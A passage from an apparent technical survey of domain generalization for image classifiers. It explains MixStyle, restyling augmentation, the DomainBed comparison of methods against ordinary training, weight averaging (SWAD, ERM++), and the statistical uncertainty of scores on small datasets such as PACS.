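The first two terms are the ordinary training loss on all three domains. The last is the dot product of two gradients, which is large and positive when the gradients are large and point in similar directions. The objective therefore favours weights at which updates that improve the model on photos and paintings also improve it on cartoons. Ordinary training lacks this term, so it can reduce the average loss by improving on whichever domain is easiest.

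On PACS with AlexNet, MLDG averaged 70.0%, against 67.2% for ordinary training. Most of the gain came from sketches, which rose from 53.1% to 59.0%. When Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to zero, which removes the rehearsal but keeps the rest of the procedure, the average was 67.9%. This suggests the rehearsal accounts for most of the gain. But the rehearsal only covers differences between the source styles, so the method still relies on the unseen style differing from them in similar ways.

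### Changing style inside the network

The approach most closely tied to these datasets changes the style of the training images while keeping their labels. A network trained on the same dog in many styles is less likely to rely on any one style.

MixStyle does this without producing new pictures. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, took the idea from style transfer research. A CNN represents an image as a stack of channels, each a grid of numbers that records how strongly a particular pattern appears at each place in the image. That research had found that the mean and standard deviation of each channel carry much of the image's style, while the arrangement of high and low values carries much of its content. AdaIN, a fast style transfer method, replaces the channel means and standard deviations of one image with those of another, then turns the result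 back into a picture.

MixStyle blends the two sets of statistics instead of replacing one with the other. Let $x$ be the features of a training image and $\tilde{x}$ those of a second image from the same batch. For each channel, let $\mu$ be the mean over all positions and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. The mixed statistics are

$$\gamma_{\text{mix}} = \lambda\,\sigma(x) + (1-\lambda)\,\sigma(\tilde{x})$$

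$$\beta_{\text{mix}} = \lambda\,\mu(x) + (1-\lambda)\,\mu(\tilde{x})$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The first image's features then become

$$\text{MixStyle}(x) = \gamma_{\text{mix}}\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \beta_{\text{mix}}$$

For example, suppose one channel has only four positions. In a photo of a dog, the top row is 2, 2 and the bottom row is 6, 6, so the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2. In a cartoon of a house, both rows are 9, 11, so the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixed mean is 7 and the mixed standard deviation is 1.5.

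Subtracting the photo's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives −1, −1 in the top row and 1, 1 in the bottom row. Multiplying by 1.5 and adding 7 gives 5.5, 5.5 and 8.5, 8.5. The channel is still low at the top and high at the bottom, and the label is still "dog", but the channel's overall level and contrast are now halfway between the photo's and the cartoon's.

Zhou and colleagues usually drew $\lambda$ from a distribution that favours values near 0 or 1, so one image's style normally dominates. They applied MixStyle at random in half of the training passes and switched it off for testing. With ResNet-18, average accuracy on PACS rose from 79.5% to 83.7%. Accuracy rose by 7.1 points on paintings and 6.7 points on sketches, and stayed at about 96% on photos.

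The gain depended on where in the network the mixing happened. In experiments that ignored the domain labels, mixing after the first three of ResNet-18's four main blocks of layers gave 82.8% accuracy, but also mixing after the fourth reduced it to 75.6%, below ordinary training. By the fourth block, the channel means contain information about the object's class, so mixing them damages the content as well as the style. The division between style and content is therefore only approximate, and it holds best in the early layers.

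### Training on restyled pictures

Researchers can also use style transfer more directly, by restyling the training images. Somavarapu, Ma and Kira (2020), in *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization*, replaced a random 10% of the training images with restyled versions. In one experiment, the styles came from an outside collection of paintings. In another, they came from the other source domains, so a photo might take on the look of a cartoon.

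The two versions performed almost equally well on PACS with ResNet-18, averaging 84.6% with styles taken from paintings and 84.5% with styles taken from the source domains. The first version is a less fair test, because it introduces painted styles even when paintings are meant to be the unseen domain. The second only partly avoids this problem, because the standard style transfer network had been trained on paintings. When Somavarapu and colleagues retrained that network without them, accuracy on paintings fell from 83.2% to 80.3%, and the average fell by about a point.

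They also checked whether the method changed shape bias. Using PACS sketches and texture images, they made a small cue-conflict set with at most 45 images per class. The average shape bias was 5.2% after training without augmentation, 8.6% with flips, crops and colour changes, and 29.1% when restyling was added. Accuracy on sketches rose in the same order, from 65.7% to 71.9% to 78.9%.

However, a new linear classifier trained on the network's features could still identify the texture 99% of the time. Restyling apparently changes which features the final layer uses more than which features the network contains.

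Cappio Borlino, D'Innocente and Tommasi (2021), in *Rethinking Domain Generalization Baselines*, asked how specialised methods compare with ordinary training once both can use restyled images. They trained the style transfer network on the source domains only, and restyled each training image with a fixed probability. They then compared ordinary training with four specialised methods, with and without restyling:

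- Rotation trains the network to recognise how far an image has been turned, as well as what it shows.
- DG-MMLD groups images into clusters by style and uses a domain classifier, as in DANN, to make the clusters' features alike.
- Epi-FCR is a form of meta-learning that trains each part of the network alongside a partner poorly suited to the current domain.
- DDAIG trains a second network to alter images so that they keep their class but fool a domain classifier.

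These are their average accuracies on PACS with ResNet-18:

| Method | Without restyling | With restyling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.5% | 84.3% |
| Rotation | 80.6% | 83.8% |
| DG-MMLD | 81.8% | 82.7% |
| Epi-FCR | 81.5% | 82.2% |
| DDAIG | 79.7% | 83.6% |

Without restyling, all four specialised methods beat ordinary training. Restyling improved each of them, but none beat ordinary training that also used it. The results with AlexNet were similar, except that DDAIG scored below ordinary training even without restyling, and Rotation stayed 0.3 points ahead with it. Some combinations may have been at a disadvantage, since Epi-FCR needs to keep the domains separate and could use restyled images only in its last stage. Even so, a researcher who compared these methods only with ordinary training without restyling would have credited them with gains that a simple change to the images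 could exceed.

### Why restyling suits these datasets

Sketches accounted for nearly two thirds of the gain from restyling in ordinary training. Accuracy on them rose by 14.6 points, from 67.0% to 81.6%, while accuracy on photos fell by about a point. Photos had little to gain because the backbone already handles them well. Restyling makes textures and colours unreliable, so the network learns to do without them, which helps on sketches because they lack both.

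PACS also meets the main condition for restyling, which is that changing an image's style must not change its correct label. A dog painted like a cartoon is still a dog, and the seven classes are easy to tell apart by shape. The channel statistics that AdaIN and MixStyle alter also vary with the domain. When Zhou and colleagues plotted these statistics for an early layer of ResNet-18, the four PACS domains formed clearly separate groups.

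More random variation alone does not produce the gain. Zhou and colleagues tried several general-purpose augmentations, including Mixup, which blends pairs of whole images, and Cutout, which blanks out part of an image. None beat ordinary training on PACS.

Restyling seems to work best when one of the available styles resembles the unseen one. When sketches were the unseen domain, Somavarapu and colleagues got 79.6% accuracy using only cartoons as a source of styles, but 74.0% using only photos and 74.5% using only paintings. Cartoons are probably the closest of the three to sketches, because they have strong outlines and flat areas of colour.

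Restyling helps less when style accounts for less of the difference between domains. On Office-Home, Cappio Borlino and colleagues found that it raised the average accuracy of ordinary training from 63.3% to 64.8%. Clipart gained 5.4 points, but the two photographic domains each lost slightly. On VLCS, whose domains are all photo collections, the average went from 72.5% to 72.3%. The VLCS result may reflect a copying error, because the published table gives identical scores for restyled ordinary training and restyled Rotation. Still, we would expect no benefit if the collections differ mainly in viewpoint, lighting and type of scene.

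In other fields, surface appearance may help determine the label. Burgert and colleagues also tested networks trained on medical and aerial images. The medical networks depended more on colour, which can help identify a type of tissue. The aerial networks depended more on texture, which can distinguish a field from a residential area. Teaching a network to ignore these features could remove useful information.

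### Use beyond domain generalization

Researchers have applied some of these methods to other problems. Zhou and colleagues used MixStyle to help match pictures of the same person taken by different cameras. When they trained ResNet-50 on one collection of such pictures and tested it on another, MixStyle raised mean average precision, a measure of how highly the correct matches rank, from 19.3% to 23.8%. *MixStyle Neural Networks for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* (2021) extended the method to unlabelled images. Li and colleagues also applied MLDG to simulated control problems, such as balancing poles of different lengths.

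Researchers also use the datasets to study test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts itself to unlabelled test images as they arrive. In federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data, each visual style in a dataset can stand in for one organisation's data. The datasets also appear in work on prompt learning, which adapts a vision-language model by adjusting only its text input.

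Domain generalization papers from 2025 and 2026 still report results on the same five datasets: PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet. Terra Incognita consists of wildlife photos from automatic cameras, with each camera location as a separate domain. Neither it nor VLCS contains artistic styles, so a method's average over the five datasets mixes style changes with other kinds of change.

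## Do specialised methods beat ordinary training on these datasets?

Each method in the previous section beat ordinary training in its own developers' experiments, but those experiments had little in common. MLDG's baseline was an AlexNet that scored 67.2% on PACS, and MixStyle's was a ResNet-18 that scored 79.5%. Image augmentation and the choice of settings also varied, so a new method might win just because its developers had tuned it better. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, an open-source testbed, to run many methods under the same conditions, and found that carefully tuned ordinary training (ERM) did about as well as the specialised methods.

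### How DomainBed compares methods

The first release of DomainBed includes ERM, thirteen specialised methods such as DANN, CORAL and MLDG, and seven datasets. Five are the photo and art datasets that recent papers still report, and the other two, Rotated MNIST and Colored MNIST, contain handwritten digits. The domains in Rotated MNIST differ in the angle of the digits, and those in Colored MNIST differ in how well a digit's colour predicts its label. On the five photo and art datasets, every method starts from the same pretrained ResNet-50 and uses the same image augmentation.

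All the methods have hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the weight of any extra penalty. For each method and each held-out domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random combinations of hyperparameters, trained networks with each, and selected one. They repeated the whole study three times with new hyperparameters, random starting values and data splits. Each published score is the average of the three repetitions, with a standard error that includes variation from the random choice of hyperparameters. They trained about 58,000 networks in all.

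### Three ways to select a model

In ordinary machine learning, a researcher would select the network that does best on spare data of the same kind as the test data, which domain generalization does not allow. DomainBed therefore compares three selection methods. Suppose the target is sketches:

- Training-domain validation sets aside 20% of the photos, paintings and cartoons, and selects the network with the highest accuracy on those images. This is reasonable if sketches are similar enough to the other styles.
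- Leave-one-domain-out validation imitates the real test. For each combination of hyperparameters, the researcher trains one network without photos, one without paintings and one without cartoons, and tests each on the style it did not see. The combination with the best average is then used to train a network on all three styles. This is reasonable if all four styles are like random draws from one larger family.
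- Oracle selection uses labelled sketches, and selects the network with the highest accuracy on them.

Oracle selection breaks the rules of domain generalization, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state that it is not a valid way to benchmark a method. They included it because some methods come without a selection procedure but may still contain a useful idea. To limit the advantage, they evaluated only the final version of each network, so they could not also use oracle selection to choose when to stop training.

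Oracle selection can still inflate a result. Networks that do equally well on photos, paintings and cartoons can differ widely on sketches, and picking the best one requires labelled sketches. The advantage can grow with the number of networks to choose from. In a larger experiment on PACS, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 100 hyperparameter combinations for ERM instead of 20. Average accuracy barely changed with training-domain validation, from 85.5% to 85.2%, but rose from 86.7% to 88.0% with oracle selection.

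This matters most when a paper compares an oracle result with a baseline that did not use an oracle. VREx, which penalises differences in loss between the source domains, scored 84.9% on PACS with training-domain validation, slightly below ERM's 85.5%. With oracle selection, VREx scored 87.2%, only half a point ahead of ERM. Comparing VREx's oracle score with ERM's training-domain validation score would give a misleading gain of 1.7 points.

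Leave-one-domain-out validation most closely resembles the real test, but it did worse than training-domain validation for many methods and datasets. ERM scored 83.0% on PACS with it. One likely reason is that hyperparameters are chosen using networks trained on two styles, while the final network trains on three. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard a method as incomplete without a procedure for selecting its hyperparameters, and recommend that whoever proposes the method specify one.

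### What DomainBed found

These are the results for ERM and some of the other methods with training-domain validation. The last column is the average over all seven datasets.

| Method | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet | Seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 66.5% | 40.9% | 66.6% |
| CORAL | 86.2% | 68.7% | 41.5% | 67.5% |
| SagNet | 86.3% | 68.1% | 40.3% | 67.2% |
| MLDG | 84.9% | 66.8% | 41.2% | 66.7% |
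| RSC | 85.2% | 65.5% | 38.9% | 66.1% |
| DANN | 83.6% | 65.9% | 38.3% | 66.1% |
| GroupDRO | 84.4% | 66.0% | 33.3% | 64.8% |

SagNet randomises style inside the network, and GroupDRO gives more weight to source domains with a high loss. Representation Self-Challenging (RSC) repeatedly removes the features the network relies on most.

Of the thirteen specialised methods, two beat ERM on PACS, four on Office-Home and two on DomainNet. CORAL was the only one to beat ERM on all three. MLDG's gain of almost three points on PACS with AlexNet disappeared with ResNet-50. Several methods did much worse than ERM on DomainNet, the largest dataset.

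Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared their ERM results with the best results in earlier papers. The highest published scores on each of four datasets (Rotated MNIST, VLCS, PACS and Office-Home) averaged 81.6%, while their ERM averaged 81.9%. They attribute part of ERM's strength to ResNet-50, since some of the earlier work used the smaller ResNet-18.

ERM did not beat the record on PACS, where three methods had higher published averages: RSC (87.8%), DSON (86.6%) and EISNet (85.8%). But RSC scored only 85.2% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran it. Mucsányi and colleagues found that RSC's developers had used the held-out styles to choose between versions of the method. That may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it, because RSC reached only 86.2% in DomainBed even with oracle selection.

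Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also conclude that no method in DomainBed beat ERM's average by more than one point, whichever model-selection method they used. Their results support this for training-domain validation, where CORAL led by 0.9 points, and for oracle selection, where it led by 0.5. With leave-one-domain-out validation, however, CORAL averaged 65.0% and ERM 63.2%, a lead of 1.8 points. About three quarters of that lead came from the four datasets without artistic styles, and CORAL was slightly behind ERM on PACS.

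They also report that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant. With only three repetitions, a test can easily miss a real difference. Taken alone, CORAL's 2.2-point lead on Office-Home is more than five times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But thirteen methods on seven datasets give 91 comparisons with ERM, and a few differences will look large by chance.

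### The limits of a negative result

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limit their claim to the network, hyperparameters and datasets they tested, since no experiment can show that a method never beats ERM. They leave readers to judge whether those choices were sensible. They also write that the result does not refute earlier work, because a stronger implementation of some method might still beat ERM. They recommend using either ERM or CORAL.

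A score close to ERM's also doesn't show that a method's main idea works. Many of the methods add a penalty to ordinary training, and the random search can choose a very small weight for it, which makes the method almost the same as ERM. This keeps the method from scoring much worse than ERM.

Later papers sometimes state the conclusion more strongly. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) says DomainBed revealed that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation, not from better algorithms. This reading is plausible, but DomainBed did not rerun each method in its original setting. Cappio Borlino and colleagues' comparison suggests a more mixed picture, since their four specialised methods beat ordinary training on PACS until ordinary training could use restyled images too.

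Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also asked whether ERM's scores were already as good as possible, because nobody knows the highest achievable accuracy on an unseen style. Later work showed that the scores could be improved considerably, and that most of the improvement did not require a specialised method.

### Averaging a network's weights

A network's accuracy on an unseen domain can change a good deal from one moment of training to the next. In *SWAD*, Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021) found that ERM on PACS reached its best validation accuracy in fewer than six passes through the training images. Accuracy then fluctuated, so the final score depended heavily on which version of the network they kept. Their method, Stochastic Weight Averaging Densely (SWAD), averages the weights of many versions instead of choosing one.

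The reasoning involves flat minima of the training loss, which we can picture as a landscape where each position is a set of weights and the height is the loss. Training moves downhill into a valley. A small change in the weights raises the loss sharply in a narrow valley but makes little difference in a wide, flat one. A new domain has a somewhat different landscape, so the loss is more likely to stay low for weights in the middle of a wide valley. Cha and colleagues found that ERM tended to stop near the edge of a valley, and that averaging several sets of weights gave one closer to the middle.

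They express this with the highest source loss within a distance $\gamma$ of the current weights $\theta$:

$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}^{\gamma}(\theta) = \max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert \le \gamma}\; \hat{\mathcal{E}}(\theta + \Delta)$$

Here $\hat{\mathcal{E}}$ is the average loss on the source images and $\Delta$ is a change in the weights. Cha and colleagues prove that the target error is at most the sum of this worst-case loss, a term for the distance between the source and target domains, and a term that depends on the number of training images. Like Ben-David's bound, this one includes a distance that nobody can calculate without target data. The bound supports looking for flat minima but does not guarantee a good score.

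SWAD works as follows:

1. Train the network with ERM at a constant learning rate, and keep measuring the loss on source images set aside for validation.
2. Start averaging when the validation loss stops falling. In their experiments, this was the first point that neither of the next two measurements improved on.
3. Include the weights from every training step from then on. An older method, SWA, takes them only occasionally and usually averages fewer than ten sets.
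4. Stop when the network has clearly begun to overfit, meaning that it fits the training images at the expense of others. On the three artistic datasets, this was when six measurements in a row were more than 1.3 times the validation loss at the start of averaging.
5. Use the averaged weights as the final network.

If averaging starts at step $t_s$ and ends at step $t_e$, the final weights are

$$\bar{\theta} = \frac{1}{t_e - t_s + 1}\sum_{t=t_s}^{t_e}\theta_t$$

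The result is a single network, so it takes no longer to classify an image than an ordinary one.

With ResNet-50, SWAD scored 88.1% on PACS, 70.6% on Office-Home and 46.5% on DomainNet. Only 2.5 points of its 5.6-point gain over DomainBed's ERM on DomainNet came from weight averaging. The other 3.1 came from training for 15,000 steps instead of 5,000, which alone raised ERM from 40.9% to 44.0%. Compared with Cha and colleagues' own ERM runs, SWAD gained 3.9 points on PACS and 3.0 on Office-Home.

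The SWAD paper also tested whether methods that improve accuracy on the source styles improve it on unseen styles. In a separate experiment on PACS, CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, raised accuracy on new images from the source styles from 96.6% to 97.6% but lowered accuracy on the unseen style from 85.3% to 83.8%. SWAD raised both, to 97.7% and 87.1%.

It is less certain that flatness explains SWAD's gain. SAM, another method designed to find flat minima, gained only 0.2 points on the unseen style in the same experiment. Cha and colleagues found that SWAD's minima were flatter than SAM's, which is consistent with their explanation. But averaging may help for other reasons, for example because it acts like a vote among many slightly different networks.

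In their tests with ResNet-50, MixStyle beat their ERM baseline by a point on PACS but scored lower on the other two datasets, with 60.4% against 67.6% on Office-Home and 34.0% against 44.0% on DomainNet.

### A stronger version of ordinary training

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, went further and asked how good ordinary training could become if researchers tuned more of it. DomainBed had tuned settings such as the learning rate, but it fixed the length of training and always used the same pretrained weights. ERM++ changes six things for ResNet-50:

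- It trains until accuracy on the validation images stops improving, cuts the learning rate to a tenth, and continues. It stops the third time that progress stalls.
- It then trains a new network for the same length of time on all the source images, including the 20% previously set aside for validation.
- It starts from weights trained on ImageNet with AugMix, which teaches a network to give consistent answers for distorted versions of a photo.
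- It trains the new final layer alone for several hundred steps before changing the rest of the network. Otherwise, the random values in that layer cause large, noisy updates that can damage the pretrained features.
- It lets the batch normalization layers, which rescale the features, adapt to the new images. DomainBed keeps them fixed.
- It averages the weights over the course of training.

This version of ERM scored 89.8% on PACS, 74.7% on Office-Home and 50.8% on DomainNet. With the standard ImageNet weights instead of the AugMix ones, it scored 88.8%, 72.6% and 48.6%, all still higher than SWAD's scores.

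Weight averaging contributed most overall. Without it, the score fell to 71.5% on Office-Home and 46.9% on DomainNet. The published PACS score without averaging is 72.3%, but this is probably a misprint, because the published average for that row is correct only if the score was 82.3%. Using all the source images added 5 points on DomainNet but only 0.2 on PACS. Teterwak and colleagues suggest that averaging helps partly because it includes weights from early in training, which keeps the network closer to its pretrained state. Otherwise, a network pretrained on photos and then trained on sketches can lose what it learned from the photos.

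ERM++ trains for longer than DomainBed's ERM, on more images and from better starting weights, so the two are not directly comparable. Teterwak and colleagues consider it fair to train on the extra images because other methods already use them to choose hyperparameters. With a shorter training limit, ERM++ still averaged 68.4% over the five photo and art datasets, compared with 68.9% with the full limit.

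Other methods also add less to a better baseline. MIRO keeps a network's features closely related to those of the pretrained network. Together, MIRO and SWAD raised ERM's average over the five datasets from 64.2% to 68.1%. Adding MIRO to ERM++ raised the average only from 68.9% to 69.4%, and lowered the PACS score by a point.

Teterwak and colleagues also tried ERM++ with ViT-B, a larger network of a different design, pretrained on 142 million images. This combination scored 96.8% on PACS, 86.7% on Office-Home and 59.8% on DomainNet, but the much larger pretraining dataset makes these scores hard to compare with the ResNet-50 results.

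### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has continued to improve training in general ways. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2025) introduced GENIE, an optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights at each step) that rescales the updates so that a few weights do not dominate training. With ResNet-50, GENIE scored 87.8% on PACS, 69.7% on Office-Home and 44.1% on DomainNet. Its average over the five datasets was 66.9%, the same as SWAD's four years earlier.

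Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *High-Rate Mixout*, tried to keep the network close to its pretrained state. At each training step, Mixout temporarily resets a random selection of weights to their pretrained values and updates only the others. The selection changes at every step, so every weight eventually gets some training. In ResNet-50, they applied this to whole convolutional filters and found that resetting 80% of them worked best and cut the estimated computation needed for training by 27%.

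High-rate Mixout scored 72.1% on Office-Home, compared with 70.5% for ordinary ERM in the same experiments. It made almost no difference on PACS (87.9% against 87.7%) and did slightly worse on DomainNet (47.7% against 48.5%). (Mixout's scores for the four PACS domains average 88.25%, so one of its published PACS figures must be wrong.) Most of the gain in its five-dataset average came from Terra Incognita. The pattern was similar with ViT-S/16, a smaller relative of ViT-B: Mixout gained 0.8 points on PACS, 1.4 on Office-Home and nothing on DomainNet.

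The following table puts the ResNet-50 results together:

| Training method | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM in DomainBed | 85.5% | 66.5% | 40.9% |
| SWAD | 88.1% | 70.6% | 46.5% |
| ERM++ | 89.8% | 74.7% | 50.8% |
| GENIE | 87.8% | 69.7% | 44.1% |
| ERM in the Mixout experiments | 87.7% | 70.5% | 48.5% |
| High-rate Mixout | 87.9% | 72.1% | 47.7% |

Perhaps the most striking result comes from the Mixout experiments, where ERM without any weight averaging almost matched SWAD on PACS and Office-Home and beat it on DomainNet. Better tuning or different starting weights may explain this, but published ERM scores with the same type of network still differ by more than the gains that many papers report. Cha and colleagues, for example, got only 84.2% on PACS with ERM.

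A weak baseline can still make a new method look good. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists ERM at 83.8% on PACS, below ERM's 2021 score. In the same comparison, Fishr beats ERM with 85.5% and SAGM with 86.4%, but both are below the 87.7% that Aminbeidokhti and colleagues got from ERM.

### Whether domain labels help

Most of the improvement since 2021 has not depended on domain labels. SWAD uses them only to put the same number of images from each source domain into every batch. Teterwak and colleagues point out that DomainBed's ERM already did this, so it also made some use of domain labels. GENIE and Mixout do not need them.

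To make more use of the domain labels, Teterwak and colleagues trained a network on all the source domains, then trained a separate copy on each domain and averaged the copies' weights. This beat ERM by about 2 points but was about 2 points worse than averaging the weights of a single network trained on all the source domains. They suggest that each domain may have too few images to train a good specialist.

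CORAL is the best evidence that domain labels can help. It needs them because it makes the features of different source domains vary in similar ways. Several teams have compared it with training that was otherwise much the same, using ResNet-50. The table shows how many points CORAL added:

| Comparison | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL against ERM in DomainBed | +0.7 | +2.2 | +0.6 |
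| CORAL with SWAD against SWAD alone | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| CORAL with GENIE against GENIE alone | +0.1 | +0.9 | not reported |
| CORAL against ERM in the Mixout experiments | −0.3 | +0.8 | −1.2 |

CORAL improved results on Office-Home in every comparison, by about 0.7 to 2.2 points. On PACS and DomainNet, its effect was small and sometimes negative. CORAL's largest gains were over DomainBed's ERM, which was also the weakest baseline on Office-Home and DomainNet. This suggests that better general training achieves some of what CORAL does.

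### The case for specialised methods

Cha and colleagues see SWAD as a complement to methods that use domain labels. Their upper bound on the target error depends on both the flatness of the minimum and the distance between domains. SWAD addresses only flatness, so they argue that combining it with a method that brings domains closer should work better. In their experiments, CORAL combined with SWAD had the highest average over five datasets, 67.3% against 66.9% for SWAD alone.

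Other papers report larger advantages. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) describes POGM, which looks for weight updates that suit all the source domains. The paper reports that POGM beat ERM on all five photo and art datasets in DomainBed, with 20 hyperparameter combinations per method. Every method used oracle selection, so the comparison is even, but the results show what POGM can achieve when labelled target images are available for choosing its settings. VREx's results on PACS show that such a lead can disappear under training-domain validation.

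Specialised methods may also be more useful when the researcher can't retrain the whole network. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) tested SaCRL on a pretrained network with fixed weights. SaCRL's average was more than 2 points above the other methods on PACS and more than 3 points above them on Office-Home. ERM scored only 62.2% on PACS in this setting. When the researchers fine-tuned an entire ResNet-18 and tested it on PACS photos, SaCRL no longer had an advantage, scoring 95.0% to ERM's 95.1%. However, photos are the easiest PACS domain and leave little room for improvement.

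Average accuracy may also be the wrong measure because, as Dwork and colleagues pointed out, it can hide complete failure on some domains. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) covers EQRM, a method that aims for good performance on a chosen proportion of domains, such as 90%, instead of the best average. EQRM beat ERM's average in DomainBed, but according to the thesis, comparing methods by averages alone can be misleading. However, datasets with only four or six domains have too few to measure how often a method fails.

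## How far can scores on datasets this small be trusted?

Many of the gains reported on PACS and Office-Home are smaller than one percentage point. A gap that small can arise by chance, because the test domain has few images and training involves random choices. Wrong labels add further error. Each dataset also covers only four or six styles, a limit that more images and cleaner labels would not remove.

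### Sampling error

Suppose we treat the 2,048 PACS paintings as a random sample of all similar paintings of the same seven objects. If a model's accuracy on all such paintings is $p$, its accuracy on a sample of $n$ of them varies around $p$ with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its score on a random sample of 2,048 images has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 2048} = 0.0088$, or about 0.9 points. About 95% of such samples would give a score within 1.7 points of 80%.

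The table applies the formula to ERM's results in DomainBed. The last two columns come from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who tested fourteen methods including ERM.

| Held-out domain | Images | ERM accuracy | Sampling error (points) | Standard error over three repeats (points) | Range over fourteen methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 1,670 | 97.2% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 96.4–97.6% |
| Art painting | 2,048 | 84.7% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 83.5–88.3% |
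| Cartoon | 2,344 | 80.8% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 75.5–80.8% |
| Sketch | 3,929 | 79.3% | 0.6 | 1.0 | 73.5–80.0% |
| Average | 9,991 | 85.5% | 0.3 | 0.2 | 82.6–86.3% |

The average score across domains has a smaller sampling error than any single domain's score because the errors partly cancel. On DomainNet, which is almost 60 times larger than PACS, the sampling error of ERM's average is about 0.07 points.

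The formula assumes that the images are independent. Some PACS sketches come from Sketchy, where several people may have drawn the same photo, so the true error for sketches is probably somewhat larger than the formula gives.

### Comparing two models on the same images

Researchers normally test both models on the same images, which makes the comparison more precise. An unusually difficult painting tends to lower both scores and leave the gap unchanged. What matters is the share of images that exactly one of the models gets right. If that share is $d$ and the difference in accuracy is $\delta$, the standard error of the difference is

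$$\sqrt{\frac{d-\delta^2}{n}}$$

For two models with about 80% accuracy, tested on separate sets of 2,048 paintings, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be 1.25 points. If both models are tested on the same 2,048 paintings, and one is right and the other wrong on 10% of them, the standard error falls to 0.7 points.

*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) gives the counts needed to do this for a real pair of models. It compares a network pretrained on web images and captions with a version fine-tuned on the PACS source domains by a method called CLIPood. Of 9,686 images, both models classified 9,121 correctly and 239 incorrectly. Only the original network was right on another 194, and only the fine-tuned version was right on the remaining 132.

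The original network was therefore ahead by 62 images, or 0.64 points, with a standard error of 0.19 points. If we ignored the pairing, the standard error would be 0.29. (The gap is only 0.2 points on the usual average, which gives each domain equal weight and includes some images missing from these counts.)

Suppose two models are tested on PACS and, in every domain, exactly one of them is right on 10% of the images. The difference between their average accuracies then has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so a gain has to be at least about 0.7 points to stand out from sampling error. SWAD's 3.9-point gain over ERM is well above that. CORAL's changes in the four comparisons in the previous section range from −0.3 to +0.7 points, so none is clearly large enough.

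The same problem affects earlier papers. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list eight methods from 2017 to 2020 with published PACS averages between 69.2% and 70.4%. Sampling error alone makes much of their ranking uncertain.

### Four domains are four test cases

A PACS score measures a method's accuracy on four styles, but researchers usually want to know how the method would do on some other style. For that question, PACS provides four observations, one per style, no matter how many images each style contains.

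We can roughly estimate the uncertainty by treating the four styles as random draws from a larger family. ERM's four scores range from 79.3% to 97.2%, and the standard error of their average is about 4 points, more than ten times the sampling error. Even this estimate is optimistic, because Li and colleagues chose the styles by hand and the four tests are not independent, since any two share two source domains.

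The same calculation applies to the gap between two methods. In DomainBed, CORAL beat ERM by 3.6 points on PACS paintings and 0.3 on photos, but lost by 0.8 on cartoons and 0.5 on sketches. The average gain is 0.65 points, with a standard error across domains of 1.0. On Office-Home, CORAL won on all four domains, by 0.7 to 4.0 points. This result is much better evidence, but with four domains it only roughly reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance.

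Counting the domains on which a method wins has a similar limit. PACS has four domains, so if two methods were equally good and the result on each domain were a coin toss, the new method would win on all four one time in 16. Winning on all four is therefore fairly weak evidence that a method would also win on a fifth style.

### How one domain moves the average

The PACS average gives every domain equal weight, but sketch scores affect the ranking of methods more than photo scores do. Across the fourteen methods in DomainBed, photo scores span 1.2 points and sketch scores span 6.5. An unusually good or bad sketch score can move a method several places in the ranking.

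MLDG, for example, averaged 84.9% in DomainBed, 0.6 points below ERM. The gap came from sketches, where MLDG scored 2.7 points lower. On the other three domains, it averaged slightly higher than ERM, 87.7% against 87.6%.

Two older published results, MetaReg and DMG, are a more extreme example. They averaged 83.6% and 83.4%, but MetaReg was 4.6 points ahead on paintings, 1.1 on cartoons and 3.1 on photos, and 8.0 behind on sketches. Anyone choosing between them for a new style would need to know whether it was more like a painting or a sketch.

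One or two domains can strongly affect a dataset's average score. CORAL's lead over ERM on PACS came entirely from paintings. On DomainNet, ERM scored 18.8% on infographics and 12.2% on quickdraw drawings, which pulled its average down from 53.6% over the other four domains to 40.9% over all six.

### Variation between training runs

Training the same method twice gives different results because the starting weights, the order of the images, the hyperparameters and the choice of validation images all depend partly on chance. DomainBed's standard errors reflect the combined effect of these factors but do not show how much each one contributes.

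Those standard errors describe the average of three runs, and a single run varies more. ERM's standard error of 1.0 on sketches implies that individual runs typically differ from their mean by about 1.7 points. For DANN, the figure is about 4 points. Both estimates are rough because three runs are too few to measure variation well.

This variation also appears in the search of 100 hyperparameter combinations that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran for ERM. When they selected models using source images, the PACS average barely differed from that of the smaller search, but accuracy rose by 1.9 points on paintings and fell by 1.5 on sketches. Reporting only one of these domains could have made the larger search look helpful or harmful, depending on the domain.

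Scores can vary widely between repeats even on a larger dataset. On DomainNet, the standard error of the average over the three repeats was 0.1 points for ERM but 9.5 for MMD, a method that matches feature distributions. This suggests that MMD's training largely failed in at least one repeat.

### Tuning against the same few targets

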